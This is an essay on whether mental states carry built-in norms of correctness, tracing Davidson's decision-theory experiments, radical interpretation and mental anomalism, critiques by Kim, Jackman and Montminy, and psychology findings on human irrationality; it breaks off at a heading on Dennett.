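# Whether Mental States Have Built-in Standards of Correctness: Davidson, McDowell and Their Critics

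## What it means for a mental state to be correct or incorrect

Normativism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions are by their nature subject to norms. A norm is a standard for what one ought to do, what one may do, or what is good. Anti-normativists reject this view. They agree that beliefs can be true or false, but hold that any "ought" that applies to them comes from our morals, our purposes or our curiosity.

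Donald Davidson and John McDowell did much to shape the dispute. Davidson, a twentieth-century American philosopher of mind and action, held that nobody can have beliefs and desires without being largely rational. McDowell, who took up Davidson's work, held that when we explain people by their beliefs and desires, we show them thinking and acting roughly as they rationally ought to. Neither claim is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009, revised 2022) finds little consensus on whether norms are essential to the meanings of words or to the contents of thoughts.

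### Attitude, content and correctness condition

Ana takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. Davidson called such a pairing of a belief with a desire a primary reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch will turn it on. Ana's belief alone would not explain what she does, since plenty of people expect rain and don't mind getting wet, and her desire would not explain it if she expected sunshine.

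Ana's belief and her desire are intentional states, which in philosophy means only that they are about something. (An intention, in the everyday sense of a plan to act, is just one kind of intentional state.) Each such state combines an attitude, such as believing, wanting or fearing, with a content, which is what the person believes, wants or fears. Ana believes that it will rain, her neighbour hopes that it will, and her cousin fears that it will. Their states have the same content but different attitudes. These states are also commonly called "propositional attitudes", a term that Bertrand Russell coined, as Ludwig notes in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*.

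A correctness condition is what has to be the case for a state to be correct. Ana's belief that it will rain is correct if and only if it will rain, however good or bad her grounds are. If she believes it because every forecast predicted rain, her belief is reasonable, even if it stays dry and she turns out to be incorrect. A belief she took from a horoscope would be unreasonable but still correct if it rained.

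Philosophers more often speak of desires as satisfied than as correct. Ana's desire to stay dry is satisfied if she stays dry, however that comes about. An intention is carried out only if the intention itself brings about the result. If Ana intends to take the umbrella, forgets, and later finds that her husband slipped it into her bag, she has the umbrella with her but has not carried out her intention.

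### Direction of fit

Suppose Ana believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The day stays fine, but someone empties a bucket of water from a balcony and soaks her. Her belief was false and her desire went unfulfilled, so both failed to match the world, but only the belief was a mistake. There was nothing wrong with wanting to stay dry, and any fault lay in what happened to her.

Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit desires, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's record,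 the mistake is in the record, even if both pieces of paper contain exactly the same words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this distinction to group believing, suspecting and expecting separately from desiring, wishing and hoping.

"Supposed to" can be read descriptively or normatively. Michael Smith (1994) gives a descriptive reading. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring p about. Ana's belief that it is raining fades when she looks out at a blue sky, but her desire to be dry persists when she feels the water from the bucket, so she looks for a towel. On a normative reading, beliefs ought to change to fit the world, whether or not they tend to. Gregory (2012) defends a reading of this kind in *Changing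 direction on direction of fit*.

Sobel and Copp doubt that either version can explain what beliefs and desires are. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she knows the look is misleading. A perception dislodges a belief only if the perceiver takes the perception to be accurate, which is itself a belief, so the account uses the notion of belief to explain belief. Some desires don't fit the account either. Sobel and Copp describe a fair-weather football fan whose desire that her team win disappears as soon as the team starts losing, though it was still a desire. They argue that the normative version has the same difficulty, since it too must specify which other states a belief ought to give way to, or else take for granted the difference between being true and being satisfied.

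This does not undermine the contrast between Ana's two states. Sobel and Copp accept that we assess belief and desire by different norms. They doubt whether such norms make a state a belief, and the shopping list example cannot settle that question.

### Four claims about the umbrella

When people say that a belief can be mistaken, they may have any of four things in mind. Applied to Ana, these are:

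1. Her belief has a correctness condition. It is correct if it will rain and incorrect if it won't.
2. Her belief ought to be correct. She ought to believe that it will rain, or may believe it, only if it will. (Philosophers call this the truth norm.)
3. Her state counts as a belief that it will rain only if she is largely rational, so that most of her other attitudes and actions make sense alongside it.
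4. Explaining her action by her belief and desire relies on norms. To say why she took the umbrella is to show that, given what she believed and wanted, taking it was the reasonable thing to do.

One can accept that Ana's belief has a correctness condition and deny that it therefore ought to be correct. On this view, calling a belief correct only classifies it, much as a meteorologist classifies a day as wet or dry without supposing that it ought to be dry. Glüer and Wikforss take this view in *Against Content Normativity* (2009), where they call the link between content and correctness conditions "normatively innocent". If Ana cares about being right, she has a reason to avoid false beliefs, but that reason comes from what she cares about and not from the correctness condition.

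The same philosopher can say that Ana's state is about rain because of how it is connected to rain, for instance because dark clouds and weather reports regularly produce it. On that view, the state would keep its content even if the rest of Ana's thinking were badly disordered. The philosopher explains why Ana took an umbrella in the same way she would explain why a window broke. People who expect rain and want to stay dry mostly take umbrellas, Ana expected rain and wanted to stay dry, and so she took one. Taking it was also sensible, but that plays no part in the explanation.

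Someone could also hold that Ana ought to believe only truths, yet allow that a thoroughly irrational person has beliefs, most of them bad ones. Or someone could agree with Davidson that a believer must be largely rational but deny that this brings in any norm. Schroeder (2003) takes the latter position in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, distinguishing the scheme by which a norm sorts things from whatever gives the norm its force. For example, an anthropologist can use a dress code to sort clothes into permitted and forbidden without thinking that anyone has to obey it. Schroeder holds that, given this distinction, Davidson's theory of mind is not normative.

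### Kinds of norm

Whether the remaining claims on the list are true depends partly on the kind of norm in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts by distinguishing norms for action, which concern what someone is to do, from norms of being, which concern what ought to be the case and are often evaluations. "Ana ought to check the forecast before making up her mind" is a norm for action. "It is good to have true beliefs about the weather" is an evaluation, and doesn't by itself require Ana to do anything. Most of the debate has been about norms for action.

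Some norms for action are instrumental, meaning that they hold for a person only because of a goal she has. If you want to stay dry in the rain, you ought to take an umbrella, but if you don't mind getting wet, you needn't. Paul Boghossian used nearly the same example in 2005 to argue that normativists must not settle for oughts of this kind. As Laurier quotes him in *What does intentional normativism require?*, Boghossian thought them uninteresting because every fact gives rise to them when combined with a suitable desire. The fact that it is raining does so too, and nobody thinks rain is normative. He held that for a thesis about meaning to be interesting, the ought must follow from the meaning alone.

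Laurier thinks this requirement is too strong. He distinguishes judgements with normative force, which cannot be true unless someone is obliged or permitted to do or think something, or has a reason to, from judgements that merely involve a normative concept. "Ana ought to take an umbrella" has normative force. "If Ana ought to take an umbrella, she will need a bigger bag" does not, since it obliges nobody to do anything, but understanding it requires understanding "ought". On Laurier's view, it would be enough for normativism if attributions of belief and desire were normative in this weaker sense. So an argument that no ought follows from "Ana believes that it will rain" could succeed without refuting his version.

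Prescriptions also differ from constitutive principles. "Leave wet umbrellas in the stand by the door" is a prescription. People can break it, and there would be little point in issuing it if they couldn't. A constitutive principle is a condition that something must meet to be a thing of a certain kind. For example, a plane figure must have three sides to be a triangle. A four-sided figure is simply not a triangle, rather than a triangle that breaks a rule.

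The rules of a game can be both constitutive and prescriptive. Ice hockey has a rule against spearing, or jabbing an opponent with the stick. The rule is part of what makes the game ice hockey, yet a player who spears is still playing and gets a penalty for it. The game requires the rule to be in place, but not that players always obey it. So when philosophers say that rationality is constitutive of having a mind, the claim can be read in two ways. If rationality is constitutive of having a mind as three sides are of being a triangle, a creature that falls far enough short of rationality has no beliefs, and there is nobody to criticise. If it is constitutive in the way the hockey rule is, the creature has beliefs and is breaking the rules. Glüer and Wikforss think that the constitutive reading rules out the prescriptive one, at least in a clear sense. As Garcia Carpintero quotes them, states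 that are "internally related" (roughly, related by their very nature) cannot also stand in normative relations.

Conditional prescriptions hide one more ambiguity, which matters whenever someone's attitudes conflict. Suppose Ana intends to stay dry and knows that she will need the umbrella. One might say:

- If Ana intends to stay dry, then she ought to take the umbrella.
- Ana ought to see to it that, if she intends to stay dry, she takes the umbrella.

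Under the first sentence, once she has the intention, she can comply only by taking the umbrella. Under the second, she can also comply by giving up the intention and deciding to get wet. Philosophers say the "ought" takes narrow scope in the first sentence and wide scope in the second.

### Does the content come first, or the norm?

Normativists who agree that a state has content only if some norm is in force can still disagree about whether the norm explains the content or the content explains the norm. Glüer and Wikforss introduced this distinction in 2009. A content-engendered norm follows from a state's having a certain content, however the state came to have it. For example, perhaps Ana ought to give up her belief if it won't rain, because the content of her belief is that it will. Similarly, a promise to return a book on Friday creates a duty to return it then.

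A content-determining norm, by contrast, helps give a state its content. One might hold, for instance, that Ana's state is about rain partly because certain rules of inference govern it, such as the rule that anyone in this state should also accept that water will fall from the sky. Similarly, a piece of carved wood is a bishop in chess because the rule about moving diagonally, among others, governs how players may move it.

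The two kinds of norm call for different defences. Someone who believes in content-engendered norms need not explain where content comes from. Believers in content-determining norms hold that it comes from norms, so they must explain how norms can be in force before there are any contentful thoughts. Glüer and Wikforss (2009) treated the two views as incompatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, a philosopher can hold both, and some do. Alan Millar, writing about words, argues that a word has its meaning because a rule-governed practice exists, and that anyone who uses the word with that meaning is thereby committed to using it accordingly.

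It also matters whether a norm attaches to the attitude or to the content. Ana's belief and her cousin's fear have the same content, that it will rain. If there is a norm against believing what is false, it might belong to believing rather than to the content. The cousin can fear that it will rain, and the neighbour can hope that it will, without either of them having to be right.

### What depends on the answer

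One thing at stake is whether psychology can be a natural science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson concluded from the role of rationality that no strict, exceptionless laws cover mental events, which therefore resist capture in the "nomological net of physical theory", meaning its system of laws. Suppes, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, agreed that psychology cannot in any important sense be reduced to the physical sciences, though he rejected many of Davidson's detailed arguments. McDowell, in passages that Macdonald quotes in *The Two Natures*, distinguishes two styles of explanation. One makes something intelligible by showing that it is as it rationally ought to be, and the other by showing that it is an instance of "how things generally tend to happen". If Ana's reasons explain her action only in the first way,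 a science that deals only with general tendencies will miss what they explain.

The other issue at stake is which creatures have minds. Ana's dog crawls under the table at the first roll of thunder. If a belief needs only a content that the weather can match or fail to match, the dog may well believe that a storm is coming. Davidson denied that nonhuman animals have beliefs or desires, though he did not deny that they have other cognitive capacities. *Davidson on Believers* tries to refute him. McDowell grants that a cat stalking a bird is really aware of the bird. But he thinks that only a creature that can step back and ask whether something is a good reason can respond to reasons as such, and that this takes language.

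## Davidson's case that having attitudes requires being largely rational, 1957 to 1974

Davidson came to his view of the mind partly through laboratory work. In the 1950s he taught philosophy at Stanford, where he and his colleague Patrick Suppes joined the psychologist Sidney Siegel in studying how people gamble. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* dates their main experiment to the spring of 1954. The three described it in a technical report in 1955 and in a book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*, in 1957.

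### Two unknowns in every bet

They were testing expected utility theory, according to which people choose as if they were doing a sum. For each option, they multiply how much they value each possible outcome (its utility) by how likely they think it is (its subjective probability), add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. But an observer sees only the choice. A man who bets on an outsider in a horse race may think the horse will probably win, or he may think it has little chance but care a great deal about the prize.

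In an earlier experiment at Harvard, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee avoided the problem by assuming that people's subjective probabilities match the real odds. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, saw no good reason to assume this. They used a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined in 1926.

Write φ for a student's utilities and s for his subjective probabilities. Suppose he doesn't care whether he gets a bet that pays x if event E happens and y if it doesn't, or a bet that pays u if E happens and v if it doesn't. Then, if the theory is right:

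s(E)φ(x) + s(not-E)φ(y) = s(E)φ(u) + s(not-E)φ(v)

Everything in this equation is unknown. But suppose we find an event E for which he never minds if we swap the prizes, so that "x if E, y if not" is as good to him as "y if E, x if not". If he prefers x to y, he can be indifferent to the swap only if he thinks E exactly as likely as not. With that event, the probabilities cancel out and leave φ(x) − φ(u) = φ(v) − φ(y). We can now tell from his choices when two differences in value are equal, which is enough to build a scale.

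Coins and ordinary dice did not work, because most people preferred to bet on one side. So the experimenters had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and no student showed a preference between them.

The subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for odd jobs at a dollar an hour. Each received two dollars to gamble with over about two hours. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, a choice as arbitrary as the zero and unit on a thermometer. Then they looked for the amounts that had other utilities on this scale. For instance, they offered a choice between a certain loss of 4 cents and a bet that won 6 cents on one syllable and lost a larger sum on the other. If a student was indifferent, the larger loss had to have a utility of −3 for him, since −1 is halfway between +1 and −3. Someone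 who valued money strictly by the amount would be indifferent when the larger loss was 14 cents. One student switched from the bet to the certain loss when the larger loss rose from 10 to 11 cents.

Once they had several such points, the experimenters used the later ones to recalculate the earlier ones. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed these checks. The experimenters then used the utilities of seven of the fifteen to measure how likely each student thought a four-sided die was to land on a given side. For five of them, the answers from three different sets of bets agreed. Four of these five put the chance below the true figure of one in four. The utilities were also fairly stable. When eight students came back days or weeks later, 42 of 48 new estimates overlapped with the old ones.

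### What Davidson took from the experiments

In *Donald Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig (2004) report two lessons that Davidson later said he had learned from decision theory. One was that a few formal conditions on simple concepts can define a powerful structure. The other was that the formal theory by itself "says nothing about the world" and gets its content from the data it is applied to. An experimenter can use a student's choice to test the theory only after assigning the student utilities and probabilities, but the method for assigning them assumes that the student's choices form a rational pattern.

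Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in their 1955 report that almost nothing a student did in the first stage could count against the theory, because they were using his choices to find his utilities. Only the later checks could fail. When one did, they concluded that the student's whole pattern of choices was inconsistent, not that he had made a mistake on that particular bet. They held that no part of the pattern was better evidence of what he really preferred than the rest.

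A later experiment went less well. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) tried to measure how much people valued things other than money. According to Moscati, seven music students chose between gambles whose prizes were classical records, and many of their choices were intransitive. For example, a student might prefer the Bach to the Mozart, the Mozart to the Brahms, and the Brahms to the Bach. This made it hard even to rank the records, though Moscati suspects that most students found them too similar. Davidson and Marschak (1958) began *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* by conceding that people do not always choose the same way when they face the same options again.

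This shows that nobody can infer numerical utilities from choices that lack a consistent pattern, but not that people who make such choices have no beliefs or desires. Two of the four students who failed the checks were very tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Presumably they wanted to do well and believed they weren't. To reach the stronger conclusion, Davidson needed an argument about attitudes in general, and he found it by thinking about how we understand what other people say.

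### Radical interpretation

Radical interpretation is working out what a stranger means and thinks from behaviour and surroundings alone, with no prior knowledge of either. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. The interpreter faces the gambling problem in a new form. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what he means by it and partly because of what he believes. As Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, explains, Davidson called holding true a "vector" of meaning and belief. He also borrowed Ramsey's solution, which was to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other. The interpreter proceeds roughly like this:

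1. She notes which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Davidson assumes that she can tell this before she knows what any sentence means.
2. She supposes that the speaker mostly believes what she herself would believe in his surroundings, and that he reasons much as she does.
3. She matches his simplest sentences with the circumstances that seem to make him hold them true.
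4. She uses these sentences to work out others that are less closely tied to what he can see and hear.
5. Where the result makes him look unreasonable, she goes back and revises it, either by changing what his words mean or by supposing that he has made a mistake.

Suppose Ana is staying in a valley whose language she doesn't know. She notices that a farmer says "dorvu" whenever it rains and at no other time. At least three combinations of meaning and belief fit what she has observed:

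| What "dorvu" might mean | What the farmer would believe whenever it rains |
|---|---|
| It is raining | That it is raining |
| The sun is shining | That the sun is shining |
| The river is about to flood | That the river is about to flood |

More behaviour alone won't show which reading is right. If the farmer brings in his washing when he says "dorvu", this fits the sunshine reading too, as long as Ana supposes that he wants to keep his washing out of the sun. She can keep any reading if she attributes strange enough beliefs and desires to him.

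Ana rules out the sunshine reading by supposing that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. The flood reading is harder to rule out, since a sensible person might expect a flood whenever it rains. Then he says "dorvu" in a light August drizzle, standing beside a dry riverbed. If the word were about floods, he would be making an obvious mistake, so Ana settles on rain.

A week later a neighbour hoses down the roof while the farmer is indoors. He hears the water and says "dorvu". He has often said the word out in the fields, so it makes more sense for Ana to suppose that he means what he always means and wrongly believes that it is raining than to decide that the word means "water is hitting the roof". Ellis quotes Davidson's remark that "Error is what gives belief its point". If people only ever held true sentences true, an interpreter could manage with meanings alone. She needs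 to attribute beliefs to explain cases where someone holds a false sentence true for an understandable reason.

### Why charity is not optional

Ana is following the principle of charity. Davidson says the interpreter should look for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". She has to judge this by her own standards, since she has no others.

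Davidson thought that an interpreter has no choice but to be charitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* reconstructs his reason. If the farmer could be wrong about most things, reason badly most of the time and want mostly bizarre things, there would be countless ways to square his behaviour with any meaning whatever, and Ana could never have grounds for choosing among them. She couldn't even say that he was badly wrong about the weather, because she would first have to know that his belief was about the weather. So she can recognise a mistake only against a background of attitudes that mostly make sense.

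On a strong reading of the requirement that attitudes make sense, the interpreter should take the speaker to agree with her as much as possible. Richard Grandy proposed a weaker rule in 1973, that she should avoid attributing errors she can't explain. The farmer's mistake about the hose is easy to explain, so under Grandy's rule she can attribute it to the farmer without reluctance. Both versions rule out a thinker whose attitudes are mostly irrational.

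At most, this argument shows that nobody could be justified in attributing attitudes to a thoroughly irrational creature. Davidson concludes that such a creature has no attitudes, but this follows only if he assumes interpretivism, the view that having attitudes is a matter of being correctly interpretable as having them. Someone who thinks of a belief as an inner state, fixed by what goes on inside the person, will say that a creature could have beliefs that no interpreter could ever work out.

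Ellis looked for Davidson's defence of interpretivism and found little. In an early article, Davidson held that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, which would at least explain why the method matters, but he later gave this up. Ellis argues that this leaves a prior conviction that the mind is open to interpretation, and that the facts about interpreters support it only if one already shares it. Ellis does not claim that the conviction is false, but a critic can accept everything Davidson says about the farmer and still ask why it shows what belief is.

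### The argument of "Mental Events"

In his paper "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson used this picture of interpretation to argue for mental anomalism, the thesis that no strict laws, meaning laws without escape clauses such as "other things being equal", involve mental concepts. The part of the argument that concerns laws linking mind and body runs as follows:

1. We assign attitudes holistically. No belief or desire explains anything except together with others, so we can't assign them one at a time.
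2. In assigning attitudes, we answer to a constitutive ideal of rationality. We must be ready to revise any assignment if another would make better sense of the person as a whole.
3. In applying physical concepts, we answer to no such ideal.
4. So no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

The conclusion follows from the premises only with a further assumption about laws. Davidson held that statements of law join predicates that we know in advance "are made for each other" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If we apply two concepts by different standards, new evidence can always make us withdraw one and keep the other.

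Jackman's *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws* illustrates this with an imaginary "cerebroscope", a device that describes anyone's brain in as much detail as we like. Every time it has detected a certain brain state, the person has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. One day it detects that state in a woman who could not reasonably believe any such thing, given everything else she says and does. According to Davidson, we should then deny that she has the belief. But she is still in that brain state, because being in it does not depend on how reasonable she is. Jackman compares the correlation between the brain state and the belief with one between rooks and small wooden towers. Even if every rook we had ever seen was a small wooden tower, this would not be a law, because what makes a piece a rook is how players may move it.

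Davidson allowed that there might be true generalisations linking brain states and beliefs, but he denied that they would be laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Jaegwon Kim to show the difference. Suppose the only red things in a room are ripe tomatoes and cherries. Then everything red in the room is edible, but we can't infer that a green book in the room would be edible if it were red. A law would support such an inference. Davidson thought a perfect match between a brain state and a belief would be a coincidence of the same kind.

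Davidson gave a related argument against strict laws linking attitudes with actions. If a man wants to eat an acorn omelette, he generally will, provided he gets the chance and no other desire overrides this one. The law for a body falling in a vacuum also has a condition, but we can check beforehand whether there is a vacuum, and we know what to allow for if there isn't. To find out whether the man has an overriding desire, we have to interpret him, and part of our evidence will be whether he eats the omelette.

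Davidson also believed that reasons cause actions. In his view, whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events under some description. Since no strict law covers events described in mental terms, these events must also have physical descriptions. Ana's decision to take her umbrella is therefore a physical event, although no strict law links decisions of that kind with physical events of any one kind. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, argues that philosophers should abandon it because it fits badly with how scientists explain why one thing causes another. But he thinks they can keep Davidson's account of what gives thoughts their content.

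### The comparison with length

Davidson compared assigning attitudes with measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive, meaning that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect the ruler or suppose that a rod had shrunk, rather than give up the rule. Nothing would count as measuring length unless transitivity held.

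Similarly, Davidson held that assigning beliefs to someone is possible only if those beliefs are consistent to some degree. When the music students' choices were circular, Davidson and Suppes were in the position of someone trying to measure rods that can't be put in order of length.

The comparison also raises a problem for Davidson. If physics has constitutive principles too, having them can't be what sets the mental apart. Measurement is also holistic, because assigning a length to one rod limits the lengths we can assign to others, yet lengths figure in strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson himself later made this point and denied that holism alone could support mental anomalism. The difference must be that the mental principles require people to be rational.

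### Why indeterminacy is not enough either

Davidson also accepted Quine's view that interpretation is indeterminate. Even after an interpreter has applied the principle of charity and gathered all possible evidence, more than one complete assignment of meanings and attitudes will fit, and no further fact makes any one of them correct. This seems to provide a short argument for mental anomalism. If all the physical facts together leave open what the farmer believes, then it seems that no law could let us infer his belief from his brain state.

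The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why this doesn't work. The first is that indeterminacy doesn't rule out strict laws from mental states to physical ones. If the farmer's brain state P1 fits three assignments of mental states, M1, M2 and M3, there might still be strict laws that anyone in any one of those mental states is in P1.

The other reason is that, at least in the least controversial cases, rival assignments differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do. Davidson thought meaning is whatever all the acceptable schemes have in common. So a law could take us from P1 to "M1 or M2 or M3", or to the common element. In "Mental Events" he acknowledged that mental anomalism would hold even if interpretation were perfectly determinate. So the argument has to rest on the ideal of rationality, and it is not obvious how that ideal supports it.

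### Kim's reconstruction

Kim offered an explanation in 1985. Let M1 be the state of believing both that it is raining and that, if it is raining, the streets are wet. Let M2 be believing that the streets are wet. According to Kim, principles as basic as the one that takes us from M1 to M2 hold necessarily: we can't make sense of someone who is in M1 but not in M2. Now suppose that there were strict bridge laws, matching each mental state with a physical state:

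- P1 ↔ M1
- P2 ↔ M2
- M1 → M2 (the rational principle)
- Therefore, P1 → P2

The conclusion is a physical law, and physical laws are contingent, meaning the world could have had different ones. But we have derived this one from a necessary rational principle. We can also derive the principle from the law, which would make a necessary truth rest on a contingent one. Kim blames the bridge laws. If we reject them, we can't derive either from the other, so the rational principle can be necessary while the physical law is contingent.

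The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davidson could not have accepted Kim's rational principle. If M1 → M2 describes what people always believe, it is a strict psychological law, and Davidson denied that there are any. He could then attribute the problem to the rational principle rather than to the bridge laws. If M1 → M2 instead describes only what people ought to believe, the derivation fails, because the fact that someone in M1 ought to be in M2 implies nothing about what state her brain will be in.

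The encyclopedia then tries a repair, on which the rational principle holds only other things being equal, but necessarily holds in that form. People in M1 sometimes fail to be in M2, but there is no possible world in which they generally fail. Together with the bridge laws, this implies that, necessarily, P1 leads to P2 other things being equal. Steven Yalowitz argued in 1997 that this is harmless, because a generalisation with exceptions doesn't make anything necessary. The encyclopedia replies that this is a confusion, because a generalisation can have exceptions in every possible world and still be generally true in every possible world. So the bridge laws would still make a physical regularity necessary when it ought to be contingent.

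Both versions share a weakness that the encyclopedia raises but leaves open. They substitute physical terms for mental ones inside a claim about what is necessary, and such substitutions are often invalid. For example, eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but it is not necessary that there are more than seven planets. If the bridge laws are contingent, as laws of nature usually are, we can conclude only that P1 does in fact lead to P2, which is an ordinary physical law and raises no problem. The argument therefore works only against bridge laws that hold in every possible world, and does not rule out the contingent ones a scientist might look for.

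### Jackman's dilemma

Jackman argues that Davidson's ideal of rationality conflates a robust conception of rationality with a minimal one, and that neither can support Davidson's argument.

On the robust conception, the ideal includes everything that we would count as rational. A perfectly rational person would believe everything that follows from her beliefs, never contradict herself, follow the evidence and want appropriate things. Nobody lives up to this, and doing so is probably beyond human computing power. So when the cerebroscope detects the rhubarb state in someone whose other beliefs conflict with the rhubarb belief in some way that isn't obvious, we have little reason to overrule it. People have inconsistent beliefs all the time. Davidson's argument depends on our having to adjust our attributions to fit the ideal, and here we don't have to. (Experimental evidence of human irrationality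 raises further questions about the thesis.)

On the minimal conception, the ideal includes only those inferences that every mind is always disposed to make. We have to respect this ideal, but a physical system might respect it too. Jackman points to Brian Loar, a functionalist. Functionalists identify a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. Loar proposed fifteen logical constraints on a believer's functional organisation. One is that someone who believes "not (p or q)" believes neither p nor q. A cerebroscope built to detect states that obey these constraints could never register a belief that violated minimal rationality. We would have nothing to correct, and there would be no reason why beliefs and functional states should diverge.

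So a robust ideal of rationality does not govern our attributions as tightly as Davidson's argument requires, while a physical theory can match a minimal one. Jackman concludes that the argument seems to work only because Davidson uses the minimal conception to claim that rationality governs the mental and the robust one to claim that nothing physical could correspond to it. Stueber, who is more sympathetic, also finds Davidson "frustratingly ambiguous" about the constitutive role of rationality.

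Both of Jackman's conceptions are lists of requirements, and the question for each is whether a believer must meet all of them. Davidson could reply that the requirement applies to the pattern as a whole, so that a believer must be mostly rational, though there is no particular inference she must always make. This would be closer to how he treated the gamblers in 1955, when a failed check counted against the total pattern and not against any single choice. It would also explain why we sometimes overrule the cerebroscope and sometimes don't, since whether we can accept one more odd belief depends on how many we have already accepted.

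I think this reply avoids the dilemma as Jackman states it, but it doesn't by itself rule out laws, because a physical system can also meet a condition on its overall pattern. Davidson would have to add that nobody can specify in advance which patterns are good enough. The argument would then depend on how loosely the standards of interpretation apply, and it would no longer be clear why it matters that they are standards of rationality.

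### Is it the norms that matter?

Montminy (2002), in *Normativité et irréductibilité du mental*, agrees with Davidson that we can't reduce mental concepts to physical ones. But he argues that this is due to holism and the flexibility of the principles of interpretation, and that the normative character of mental concepts is irrelevant. He considers and rejects three arguments in which Davidson tries to derive irreducibility from norms.

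Ana's dealings with the farmer show what flexibility might be. She wants him to have true beliefs, sensible desires and words that keep their meanings. When he says "dorvu" at the sound of the hose, she can't have all three, so she takes one of his beliefs to be false. On another day she might decide that he was joking, or that the word has a second meaning. She has no formula for how much truth to give up for the sake of consistency. Measuring rods is also holistic, but nobody has to weigh the transitivity of "longer than" against a competing principle. This could explain why holism is compatible with strict laws in physics but not in psychology, without appealing to what anyone ought to believe.

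However, flexibility must mean more than complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against William Child, who argued in 1993 that explaining people involves too much contextual detail for strict laws. A law stating exactly when a struck match will light would also need a huge number of conditions. So someone who agrees with Montminy must hold that the principles of interpretation have no fixed order of priority, not merely that nobody has written one down.

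A defender of Davidson might answer that the principles Ana weighs are themselves norms of rationality, and that they are flexible because rational demands can conflict. For example, one principle tells us to accept whatever hypothesis our total evidence best supports, and another tells us to change as few beliefs as possible. A person with limited time often can't satisfy both. According to the encyclopedia, Davidson never settled whether such principles have an objective ranking. If they have none, then norms do play a part in ruling out strict laws, but only because they are flexible. Any other unranked set of principles would have the same effect. (Schroeder denies that Davidson's theory is normative at all.)

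In later writings Davidson sometimes argued for mental anomalism without mentioning rationality. He said that we define mental concepts partly by the causes and effects of mental states, and that strict laws do not use concepts defined in that way. But many concepts in biology are also causal, so if this argument works, biology has no strict laws either. Davidson would then keep his conclusion about laws but lose what he thought was special about the mind.

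## Whether findings of human irrationality refute the thesis, 1981 onward

Davidson held that anyone who has beliefs must be largely rational. Psychologists have found simple problems that most people get wrong. Since about 1981 philosophers have argued over whether such findings count against Davidson's thesis, and over how much rationality a believer needs.

### Four cards and a bank teller

The psychologist Peter Wason devised his selection task in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule, "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and asks which cards you must turn over to find out whether it is true. The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants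 to go with even numbers too.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task* (1970), Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled four experiments with 128 participants. Fifty-nine picked the equivalents of E and 4, 42 picked E alone, and five gave the right answer.

The other classic problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That option can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction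 fallacy.

Later researchers have found both mistakes again, but how many people make them depends heavily on how the experimenter puts the question. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2018) analysed 228 experiments with Wason's task and found the same few selections of cards recurring. When Griggs and Cox (1982) gave forty students in Florida a rule about the drinking age, with cards for beer, Coke and two people's ages, 29 chose correctly. None of the forty solved a version with letters and numbers. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda problem and found that 58 per cent of students working alone committed the fallacy, compared with 33 per cent of those offered a small payment for the right answer. Among paid groups of three, about one in ten committed it.

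Davidson's point that we can recognise mistakes only against a mostly rational background applies here too. To count a student's choice as an error, the experimenter has to assume that the student read the description, understood the question and ticked the box he meant to tick. This answer works if the thesis requires only that people be *largely* rational, but it doesn't help someone who explains belief in terms of perfect rationality, as the American philosopher Daniel Dennett seemed to do.

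### Dennett's intentional stance

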